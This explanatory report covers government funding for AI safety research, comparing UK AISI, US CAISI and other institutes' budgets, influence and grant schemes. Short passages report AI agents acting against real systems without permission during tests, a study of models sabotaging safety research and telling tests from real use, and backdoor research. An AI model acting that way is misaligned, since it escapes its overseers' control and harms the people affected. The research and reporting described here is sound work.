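# Government funding for AI safety research, and whether specialising in governance, evaluation or verification brings influence

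## What counts as public funding for AI safety, and what counts as influence?

AI safety research aims to understand, measure or reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Governments pay for it through state testing institutes, research grants, mission agencies and defence programmes. Most of these governments have no domestic company that builds the most capable models, since nearly all of those models come from the United States and China. Several have therefore specialised in writing rules for AI, testing it, or working out how to check whether agreements about it are kept. They expect this to give them a say over technology that other countries make. Whether it does is hard to judge, partly because the terms are used loosely. "AI safety funding" can mean a few salaries or a supercomputer, and "influence" can mean anything from changing a law to being invited to a meeting.

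### The basic terms

AI safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), testing, security against misuse, and methods for checking developers' promises. In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against real systems and people without permission while researchers were testing their abilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

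A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was in mid-2026. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Capability is hard to define in law, so California's Senate Bill 53 uses the amount of computation instead, and counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

An AI middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but still matters as a market, a rule-maker or a research base. Schwab and colleagues use California's computing-power threshold to decide which developers count as frontier. Canada is a middle power by this test, though a fairly close call. The Canadian company Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models, but outside estimates of its computing power put it below the threshold. France is in the same position with Mistral AI. Britain is harder to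 classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. US CAISI, the American government's testing and standards body, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai published the model's weights, so anyone could download it, and CAISI needed no permission to test it. Most of the leading American models are closed. An outsider needs pre-deployment access to test one of them before its public release, and the developer grants that access voluntarily unless a law requires it.

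Measuring is hard even with access. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, but a tester who doesn't read every step the agent took can miss a serious mistake.

Verification means checking whether a developer or a state is keeping a stated commitment about AI, without relying on its word. It is different from evaluation, though people often confuse the two. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that his administration has not said how it will monitor what they do. A verification scheme would fill that gap. For instance, an inspector might compare a company's records with what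 its executives had signed.

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models, does or funds research on their risks, and advises the state. The standard example is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

### How the state became a funder

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for it on 24 April 2023. Safety was only part of its brief. In the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers emphasised "sovereign" British capability, better public services and economic growth at least as much as safety.

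Within months, safety became the taskforce's main focus. On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government launched the institute a week later at Bletchley Park, where it was hosting the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed to work together on safety evaluations. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers described the institute as the first state-backed organisation of its kind.

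Other governments moved quickly. The United States and Japan appointed leaders for their own institutes in February 2024, and the EU's AI Office and a French evaluation centre followed by July, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a Digital Trust Centre it had opened in 2022. These bodies have less in common than their shared label suggests. Only the EU AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, and the Centre for Future Generations argued that it was not really a safety institute.

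The word "safety" went out of favour almost as fast. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although he announced a new criminal misuse team the same day. The core of that work does seem to have survived. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government still warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them.

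In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed UK AISI. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, he moved the institute into that office, at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption.

The American change went further. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. By March 2026 the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed spreading AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas, which also included tracking competition with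 China (NIST, 2026).

The centre's name then changed again. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" without changing which technologies the term covered, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Within two weeks, news reports were using a new name for the centre, and its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms that the name is official. "US CAISI" is still the most convenient label for the centre under all its names, with "US" added because Canada's institute has the same initials.

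The centre's mandate is now both to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Associated Press found that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had begun to supervise the centre informally.

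### Which money counts

A mandate like that makes safety funding hard to measure. If some of an institute's staff promote exports, its budget overstates what the government spends on risk. Whole AI budgets have the same problem on a larger scale, because they combine research on risks with several other kinds of spending.

Much of the other money supports AI in general. Some of it is industrial policy, such as Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which launched in April 2026 and invests in domestic companies like Isomorphic Labs, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Adoption money pays for hospitals, schools and ministries to use AI. It may cover some checking that the products work, but its purpose is to get them into use.

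Cyber defence is the hardest to separate out. In June 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to prioritise defending national security, military and civilian government networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Attackers increasingly use AI, so this work reduces harm from AI in some sense, but most of it is not research. Measuring how well a new model can break into a network counts as AI safety research, as does inventing a new defence against that model, but patching the network does not. The June order falls into both categories, because it also asks for a month of access to advanced models before publication (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

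In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce, on top of about £900 million for computing. The British total for AI safety funding therefore depends heavily on whether the computing money is counted.

| What one decides to count | What that takes in | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All public money for AI in the package | A supercomputer, a computing resource for researchers, and the taskforce | About £1 billion |
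| The taskforce only | Model infrastructure, public-service procurement, work on safety and reliability | £100 million |
| Research on risks only | The safety work inside the taskforce | Not stated |

The total in the second row is a tenth of that in the first, and the row that matters most for AI safety research has no figure. Writers have assumed one instead. The Centre for Future Generations, in its 2024 comparison of institutes, listed UK AISI's funding as £100 million. Ministers had originally announced that money for infrastructure and procurement, though most of it may have gone to AISI, given how soon the taskforce turned to safety.

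The boundary between safety work and other AI work was easier to see for a while after November 2023. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that safety research and evaluations went to the new institute, while the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building British capability stayed in the department. Burnham's reorganisation has brought UK AISI and public-sector adoption back into one department, so a future Cabinet Office total for "AI" will need to be split in the same way.

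### Four kinds of influence

Spending can be counted, at least in principle, whereas a claim of influence is a claim that something caused somebody to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. There are four kinds of influence, depending on whose decision changed.

- A specialist body can influence its own government. UK AISI has good channels for this. In September 2026 its technology chief, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, under an appointment that the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A channel is not yet a changed policy, though.
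- It can influence developers' conduct. A company might fix a weakness, delay a release or tighten a safeguard because of what an outside tester found.
- It can produce tools and rules that others adopt. Another country's institute might run its tests, or another legislature might copy its law. The best-known version is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because companies apply them everywhere or other lawmakers imitate them.
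- It can affect what the United States and China accept, for example by making an agreement between them possible to check. Sceptics think this is close to hopeless. Schwab and colleagues summarise the view of the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.

These don't stand or fall together. An institute could matter a great deal to its own ministers and not at all in Beijing.

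For all four, influence starts with access, which means a model to test, a minister who reads the memo, or a seat at the negotiating table. But access alone does little to secure it. The specialist still has to find something, the finding has to reach a person with power over the decision, and that person has to act differently because of it. Any of these steps can fail. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no power to act on its own findings.

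US CAISI's experience suggests that a government body can test a model without having much influence on policy towards it. In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. US CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and the centre's head reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations "seem to have had little influence", according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. US CAISI had skilled staff and was testing a model from its own country. A foreign institute would find it harder to influence such a decision.

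Anyone claiming influence has to say what changed, who reports it, and whether it would have happened anyway. The last is hard to establish because nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without UK AISI. Some evidence comes fairly close, such as a decision-maker's reasons written down at the time, or a release plan that changed straight after a test result arrived. An institute's account of its own achievements is much weaker evidence. Praise from a developer is somewhat better, but companies have their own reasons for staying on good terms with governments.

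UK AISI's strongest-looking credential, its record of finding vulnerabilities in new models, is a useful case for trying out the test. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that US CAISI found. At a minimum, the developers learned of specific weaknesses and disclosed them. Their own public statements are decent evidence of this. It is much less clear whether the same thing would have happened without UK AISI. Transformer credits it with routinely finding problems that other government agencies overlook, but the relevant comparison is with the developers' own testers and the private firms they hire, who might have found the same vulnerabilities soon afterwards.

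## How much do governments spend on AI safety research?

The best-known figures are for two testing bodies. Britain gives UK AISI about £60 million a year, and the United States gives US CAISI about $10 million. Both figures are reasonably reliable, but neither is a national total, because much of each country's safety research happens in universities, military research agencies and national laboratories. Governments usually publish their budgets by organisation rather than by purpose, so anyone who wants a national total has to calculate it themselves.

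Estimating government spending on AI safety research takes three numbers for each programme: its budget, the number of years the budget covers, and the share that goes to AI safety research. Dividing the budget by the years and multiplying by the share gives the programme's annual spending on safety research. The total is the sum across programmes, excluding any budget already included in another. For most countries, at least one of the three numbers is missing. Britain comes closest to supplying all of them, though its figures still take some work to interpret.

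### Britain's £66 million, £240 million and £120 million

A September 2026 column in Mint called UK AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, citing £240 million that the institute received in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The column didn't explain how the two sums were related. The £66 million is not an instalment of the £240 million, and the institute did not have the combined £306 million to spend in one year.

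In research plans published in October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then UK AISI's parent department, gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, which ended in March 2026, and £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The four later years add up to £240 million, and including 2025/26 brings the five-year total to £306 million.

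The £240 million settlement looks less generous when broken down by year. The institute's budget falls by 9% in 2026/27 and then stays at £60 million a year in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Knowing its budget four years ahead is useful to an institute that has to recruit specialists, but the settlement does not fund an expansion, and DSIT noted that the money was for maintaining current operations.

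It is also a budget, not a record of spending. DSIT warned that it would move money between years and away from programmes that underspent, and that its figures might not match the final accounts.

According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI in Britain. Adding the two figures would count the institute's funding twice. Treating the whole £2 billion as safety spending would be a bigger mistake, because the plan also pays for a twentyfold increase in computing power for researchers and up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies.

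UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, has a separate £1.6 billion AI plan over four years, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. That is nearly seven times UK AISI's funding for a similar period. Some of it probably supports safety research, but the share is unknown, and DSIT described the plan's purpose as strengthening British leadership in AI.

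On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget (the government's main yearly statement on tax and spending), ministers promised UK AISI an "additional" £120 million. This is the newest figure and the hardest to use, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave no period for the money. The omission is odd because the same announcement gave a three-year period for the £23 million going to a new AI Economics Institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which summarised the Budget itself, also included the £120 million without a period.

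The annual figure depends heavily on the period. The table below adds the £120 million to the planned £60 million a year and compares the result with US CAISI's $10 million, at $1.34 to the pound.

| If the £120 million lasts | Extra per year | UK AISI's annual budget | Multiple of US CAISI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million | 24 |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | 13 |
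| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | 12 |

Three years is a reasonable guess, since it would match the AI Economics Institute and run to the end of DSIT's existing plan. If the institute receives all the money by March 2030, its total for the four years from 2026/27 will be £360 million, however ministers divide it up. That is 50% more than the original settlement and, unlike that settlement, would pay for real growth.

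The trade body techUK, which had lobbied for more money for UK AISI, treated the sum as new. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) distinguished the AI security money from the quantum computing money, which techUK said the government had repackaged.

### How much of the October package was for safety?

The institute's £120 million was part of a larger package, which Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms". A few days earlier, techUK's chief executive had put it at more than £600 million. Both figures were accurate at the time, because the package grew between the two statements. The priced items in the Treasury's 24 October announcement add up to £621 million. By Budget day the government had added £40 million for a unit on rogue AI agents, £24 million for cyber security in public services, £60 million for a fund for AI projects across government,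 and another £20 million for buying research from British companies, bringing the total to about £765 million.

Most of this isn't AI safety research.

| Part of the package | Amount | Is it AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | Yes |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Partly: it will build ways to monitor rogue agents, but also respond to incidents |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Arguable for the £100 million laboratory, mostly no for the rest |
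| Cyber defence | £154 million | Mostly no |
| Investment in, and purchases from, British AI companies | £140 million | Mostly no, though some purchases cover AI security |
| Chip design academy | £18–20 million | No |
| Local partnerships, a prize, economic research and AI across government | £128 million | No |

On the narrowest count, £120 million out of £765 million, or 16%, pays for AI safety research. Including the whole agentic unit raises the share to 21%.

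The biosecurity laboratory is the borderline case. HM Treasury described its job as applying AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats. This is a reason to exclude it, since the laboratory would use AI as a tool rather than study it. But ministers presented it as a response to risks that AI is increasing, and a new method for detecting an AI-assisted biological attack would be a defence against misuse. Including the laboratory raises the share to 34%, so two careful people could reach estimates for the same package that differ by a factor of two.

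OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which let its researchers use the companies' models for free. The credits are worth up to twice what the government is putting into the laboratory, but they don't count as public money. They presumably cost the companies less than their face value, which reflects the price of using a model rather than the cost of running it.

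*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, appears to give every British sum in euros instead of pounds. The dollar conversion shows that this is a mistake. The reprint equates "100 million euro" with $134 million, and Hürriyet Daily News converted UK AISI's £120 million into $161 million, at the same rate of $1.34 to the pound. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also uses pounds. Because a euro is worth less than a pound, converting the reprint's figures from euros would understate the British spending.

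### The American $10 million and what it leaves out

The Associated Press (2026) reported at the end of November that US CAISI receives about $10 million a year. Its budget has hardly changed since it was the US AI Safety Institute, despite changes to its name and mission. In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) that the institute could have at most $10 million for the 2024/25 financial year.

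Congress sets the American budget one year at a time, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out in 2024, whereas UK AISI has a plan that runs to 2030. An American manager therefore can't promise a scientist funding for a four-year project.

But the United States has never put most of its research money through a body like US CAISI. At least four other parts of the government pay for work that fits the definition of AI safety research:

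- The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants to universities. In 2023 it opened a programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, with some of the money coming from the foundation Open Philanthropy.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for defences against inputs that trick AI systems into making mistakes.
- IARPA does similar work for the intelligence agencies. Its TrojAI programme looked for hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger.
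- The Department of Energy's national laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons that no private company can match, and have helped to test whether AI models give away dangerous nuclear information.

The $10 million excludes all of this spending. Adding it would mean deciding, programme by programme, what share is about serious harm from advanced AI. TrojAI would clearly count, since a backdoor in a capable model could do a lot of damage. A grant to make a warehouse robot drop fewer boxes would not, even if its title included the word "safe". Much of the NSF's and DARPA's work lies somewhere between the two, and some of it predates modern general-purpose models but still applies to them. The NSF programme also includes a foundation's money, which needs its own column because counting it here would overstate government spending.

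The British figure is also incomplete. It leaves out the separate Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8.22 million of government money, according to Sims, and whose partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It also leaves out ARIA, a British agency modelled loosely on DARPA, which has £220 million for 2026/27 in DSIT's plans and spends some of it on AI safety. UK AISI runs a £5 million Challenge Fund that makes grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). That money may well come out of the institute's own budget, so adding it would risk double counting.

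The British omissions are probably proportionally smaller, because Britain has concentrated so much of its effort in one institute. UK AISI does research, awards grants and tests models. The US spreads those jobs across several agencies, and US CAISI has a narrower role. Comparing the two bodies therefore means comparing most of Britain's visible effort with a small part of America's.

### One comparison, worked through

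UK AISI's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, or $88.4 million at $1.34 to the pound. That is nearly nine times US CAISI's $10 million. The Associated Press put the ratio at about eight to one because the British budget fell to £60 million ($80.4 million) in 2026/27. The AP evidently left out an extra £120 million that the government had announced five weeks earlier.

The gap between the two institutes in 2025/26 was about $78 million, which is large for a testing body but small for the American research system. If the NSF, DARPA, IARPA and the national laboratories together spent $78 million a year more on AI safety research than their British equivalents, the two countries would be level. They may or may not do so, but the United States could be spending more overall despite the nine-to-one ratio between the two institutes.

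Adjusting for population widens the spending gap. Britain has about 69 million people and the United States about 340 million, so the British institute costs roughly $1.28 per resident a year and the American centre about three cents, a ratio of more than forty to one.

Spending per head is a fair measure of how much a country is willing to pay. Total spending is more useful for judging whether an institute might find something that matters to a developer, because testing a new model for biological dangers takes the same experts and computing power whether the country has six million people or 340 million. The Center for AI Policy preferred to compare spending with the size of a country's AI industry. The American figure looks worst by that measure, because the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with a safety institute.

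Totals that cover several years distort comparisons more than any of these choices. Comparing Britain's £240 million with America's $10 million gives a ratio of 32 to one, which is four times too high because the British figure covers four years and the American figure covers one. Canada's safety institute has less to spend each year than US CAISI, even though its C$50 million looks like five times the American figure. That money has to last five years, and C$10 million a year is worth less than US$10 million.

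The error can also make a budget look too small. The Centre for Future Generations described UK AISI's initial £100 million as "secured until 2030". Spreading that sum over the seven years from 2023 gives about £14 million a year, less than a quarter of the real annual budget. The Centre explained further down that the government had separately promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding, but a reader who copied the number from the table would miss this.

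### The countries side by side

For most other countries, the Centre for Future Generations' comparison is still a useful starting point, though its figures date from 2024. By then, Japan and France had not published clear budgets for their institutes, and South Korea and Australia were still planning theirs.

| Body | Amount | Years covered | Status | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
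| UK: UK AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Budgeted | Testing and research on risks | DSIT |
| UK: UK AISI | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Budgeted | Maintaining current operations | DSIT |
| UK: UK AISI | £120 million | Not stated | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| UK: Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | First round only | Announced | Joint research with universities and security agencies | Sims |
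| US: US CAISI | About $10 million | Each year | Budgeted | Testing and standards | Associated Press |
| EU: AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up period, length not stated | Moved from existing budgets | Enforcing the AI Act, codes of practice, testing | Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada: safety institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Budgeted | The institute as a whole | Centre for Future Generations |
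| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million (US$37 million) | Set-up grant of 2022, length not stated | Granted | Testing, safer model design, tracing AI-made content | Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan: safety institute | Unclear in 2024 | – | – | Test methods and possible standards | Centre for Future Generations |
| France: AI evaluation centre | Unclear in 2024 | – | – | New tests and the equipment to run them | Centre for Future Generations |
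| South Korea and Australia: planned institutes | No detailed plans in 2024 | – | – | – | Centre for Future Generations |

The figures in the "Amount" column don't add up to a meaningful total, because they are in different currencies, cover different periods, and include both money that governments have promised and money that bodies have already received.

Annual figures are easier to compare, but for the EU and Singapore they require an assumption. The Center for AI Policy assumed that the EU's set-up money would last five years, which comes to €9.3 million a year. The same assumption gives Singapore's centre about US$7.4 million a year. Canada's institute has C$10 million, or about US$7 million. All of these are close to the American $10 million. The American budget is therefore about normal for the institutes with published figures, and Britain's is the exception, though the United States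 does spend little on its testing body relative to the size of its AI industry. The Center for AI Policy conceded roughly this when it called the American figure "middling at best" on an annual basis, although its article's headline was about the US spending far less than its peers.

This ranking is uncertain. If the EU's money were meant to last two years, the AI Office would have had more than €23 million a year, over twice the American budget. The comparison also overstates research spending by bodies with broad remits. The AI Office spends part of its money on enforcing a law, which may well reduce harm but isn't research. Singapore's centre works on digital trust in general, and it received its grant before it became a safety institute.

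Because Singapore has only about six million residents, its grant amounts to over US$6 per person, several times what Britain spends per person in a year. Spread over five years, however, the grant comes to about US$1.20 per person per year, slightly less than the British figure.

Adding up countries' spending to get a world total could also lead to double counting, because governments pay into each other's research programmes. DSIT's plans include £8.7 billion over four years for Britain's contribution to EU programmes, chiefly Horizon Europe, which funds research across the continent. If Horizon Europe paid for a project on controlling AI agents, an analyst who counted the project under the EU, and a share of Britain's contribution under the UK, would count some of the same money twice.

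In several countries the safety institute is part of a bigger public body, which makes its budget hard to identify. Japan's is inside a government agency that promotes information technology. The French centre belongs to two existing organisations, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory. India's works through a network of universities and other partners, under a national AI programme that mostly funds other things, such as computing power and start-ups. In these cases, researchers may be doing a lot of safety work while their salaries appear in another organisation's accounts.

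### Why China is so hard to measure

The same problem is acute in China, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A research programme with the word in its title might be about keeping a powerful model under human control, protecting a network from hackers, or stopping a chatbot from giving politically forbidden answers. An analyst who translated every such programme as "AI safety" would get a huge total, but might find very little by counting only those that closely match Western terms.

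The central government funds science through its ministries and a national science foundation, while provinces and cities support their own laboratories. Some of these laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, both train large models and publish research on their dangers. An outsider could learn almost nothing about such a laboratory's safety spending from its total budget, since the same staff and computers may serve both purposes.

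China also has no obvious equivalent of UK AISI whose budget could indicate its total spending. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research centres. Even a tiny budget for the association would be weak evidence that China does little safety research, because the members would be paying for the work themselves.

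So there is no sound basis for ranking China above or below Britain or the United States. A useful estimate would probably have to count the Chinese scientists who publish on alignment, testing or misuse and estimate what they cost, rather than start from budgets. This would miss classified and unpublished work, but it would avoid the ambiguity of *anquan*, because a reader can see what a paper is about.

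### How large are these sums?

Even the British budget is small compared with other public research spending. UK AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the same four years. In 2026/27, the Met Office, the national weather service, is due to receive £327 million, more than five times as much as UK AISI.

The institute had just over 100 technical staff by 2026 and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The £66 million works out at about £660,000 per technical employee, far more than a civil service salary, so much of it must go on other staff, computing power and outside research.

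Private investment in AI is far larger than government spending on AI safety. The consultancy Public First estimated that investment in open-source AI research and development in Britain is worth £694 million a year. That is more than eleven times UK AISI's annual budget, though it covers only one part of the industry in a country that makes few of the leading models. The estimate deserves some caution, because techUK cited it while asking the government for a tax credit for this kind of investment. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the investment would still exceed the institute's budget.

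## How does the money reach researchers, and what does it buy?

Money for AI safety research usually takes one of four forms, all of which Britain has used: a salary in a state institute, a grant to outside researchers, a programme commissioned by a mission agency, or free use of computers and models. The form determines who picks the research questions and how soon work on them starts.

### Hiring researchers into the state

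A government can employ researchers directly, in which case managers choose the work. Building a team is slow, but an existing team can start a new project without advertising a call, convening a panel or signing a contract.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of work this route suits. The researchers gave models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that can might behave well only when tested. The models' guesses were close to chance. This second test required records of real use, which UK AISI had because its own staff work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An outside group would have had to find such records first. The paper also warns that a model might sabotage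 research only when it was confident of getting away with it, in which case the evaluation could miss the problem.

Recruitment is the weak point. The institute can compete to some extent, since its technical staff include senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. But developers can pay far more than a civil service and can also offer shares. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight jobs. At least four were open-ended "expressions of interest" rather than ordinary vacancies, including one for a research director. That may mean senior researchers are hard to find, or only that the institute likes to keep a pool of candidates.

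Ministers can also redirect an institute's staff, as US CAISI's history shows. A professor with a signed grant is harder to redirect.

### Open calls, and how the Alignment Project works

An open call lets a government fund people it would struggle to hire. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and are unlikely to become British civil servants. Both have funding from the Alignment Project, UK AISI's largest grant scheme, to apply their methods to controlling AI systems.

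UK AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 and set its two questions in *Our priority research areas*. One is how to stop AI systems carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them. The other is how to design systems that don't attempt them. Applicants chose their own way of answering, and UK AISI's *How to apply* set out what would happen next:

1. By 10 September, each team sent in a short outline of its idea.
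2. UK AISI's researchers reviewed the outlines and aimed to announce a shortlist on 17 September.
3. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its proposal with one of those researchers, called its research sponsor. The full version was due on 15 October.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. UK AISI aimed to tell applicants between 5 and 19 November.
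5. Winners would start within about two weeks of signing an agreement, and UK AISI would pay them monthly in arrears as they reported progress.

On this timetable, a researcher could start work a little over four months after first reading the call. That is fast for a government. The EU's Horizon Europe normally allows eight months between an application deadline and a signed grant. But the British government did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026, though the winners may have heard earlier.

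Demand far exceeded the available money. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The successful applicants came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). Teams could also get cloud computing and regular advice from UK AISI's scientists.

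The portfolio leans towards theory. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from unwanted results. The method may not work at scale, and the grant funds research to find out whether it does.

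The scheme's speed also made hiring difficult. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while projects in the wider scheme could run for up to two years. A university can take most of six months to hire a junior researcher. When applicants raised this complaint at a briefing in August 2025, UK AISI replied that applicants could build hiring time into their plans or, if necessary, start as late as March 2026. Payment in arrears is also harder for a two-person charity than for a university, because the charity may struggle to cover wages while it waits. UK AISI offered advance payment only in exceptional cases. About 700 teams submitted outlines that did not advance, and they received no individual feedback.

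### How much do AI companies pay towards it?

The Alignment Project began with about £15 million. In February 2026 UK AISI announced another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's share of the total, about £27 million, is therefore about 21%.

Companies as a group supplied at least that much, because Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the project and UK AISI gave no figures for them. Excluding OpenAI's money, the February increase was £6.4 million. If Microsoft supplied half of that, Microsoft and OpenAI would together account for 33% of the total, before counting anything from Anthropic or Amazon.

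This is worrying because developers have a stake in what the research finds. A company might prefer work that makes its products easier to sell over work suggesting that it should delay a product. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI replied that its money does not influence which projects are selected and only lets more of the already vetted projects go ahead. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects.

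The dates support OpenAI's reply, since its contribution became public four months after full proposals were due. That defence is weaker for Anthropic and Amazon, which were backers from the start. UK AISI's rules allow each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, so "the institute chooses" is a simplification, though there is no sign that Anthropic or Amazon used this to block a project.

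Company money could also influence UK AISI's testing, even if it doesn't affect its choice of grants. The institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it hopes they will fund more research, it has a reason to soften its findings. The risk looks modest so far. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget and goes to outside researchers, and the institute has kept finding vulnerabilities in both companies' models.

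Some of the conflicts involve non-profits. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as few goals of its own as possible, checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The advisory board guides the project's research focus and is separate from the selection board, and UK AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. Still, in a small field, many of the best-qualified advisers will also be applicants or have colleagues who are.

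### Commissioning a programme

A mission agency starts from a goal and appoints a director, who decides what needs building and then looks for teams to build it. A British example is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA led by the mathematician David Dalrymple, known as davidad.

Dalrymple's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper". Before an AI system could act on something like a power grid, the gatekeeper would check a mathematical proof that the action stayed within agreed safety limits. One strand of the programme would build tools for writing and checking these proofs. A second would train specialised AI systems to use the tools. ARIA had set aside £18 million for this second strand, as much as forty average Alignment Project grants. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited bids by 1 October 2025 for work lasting until the end of 2027.

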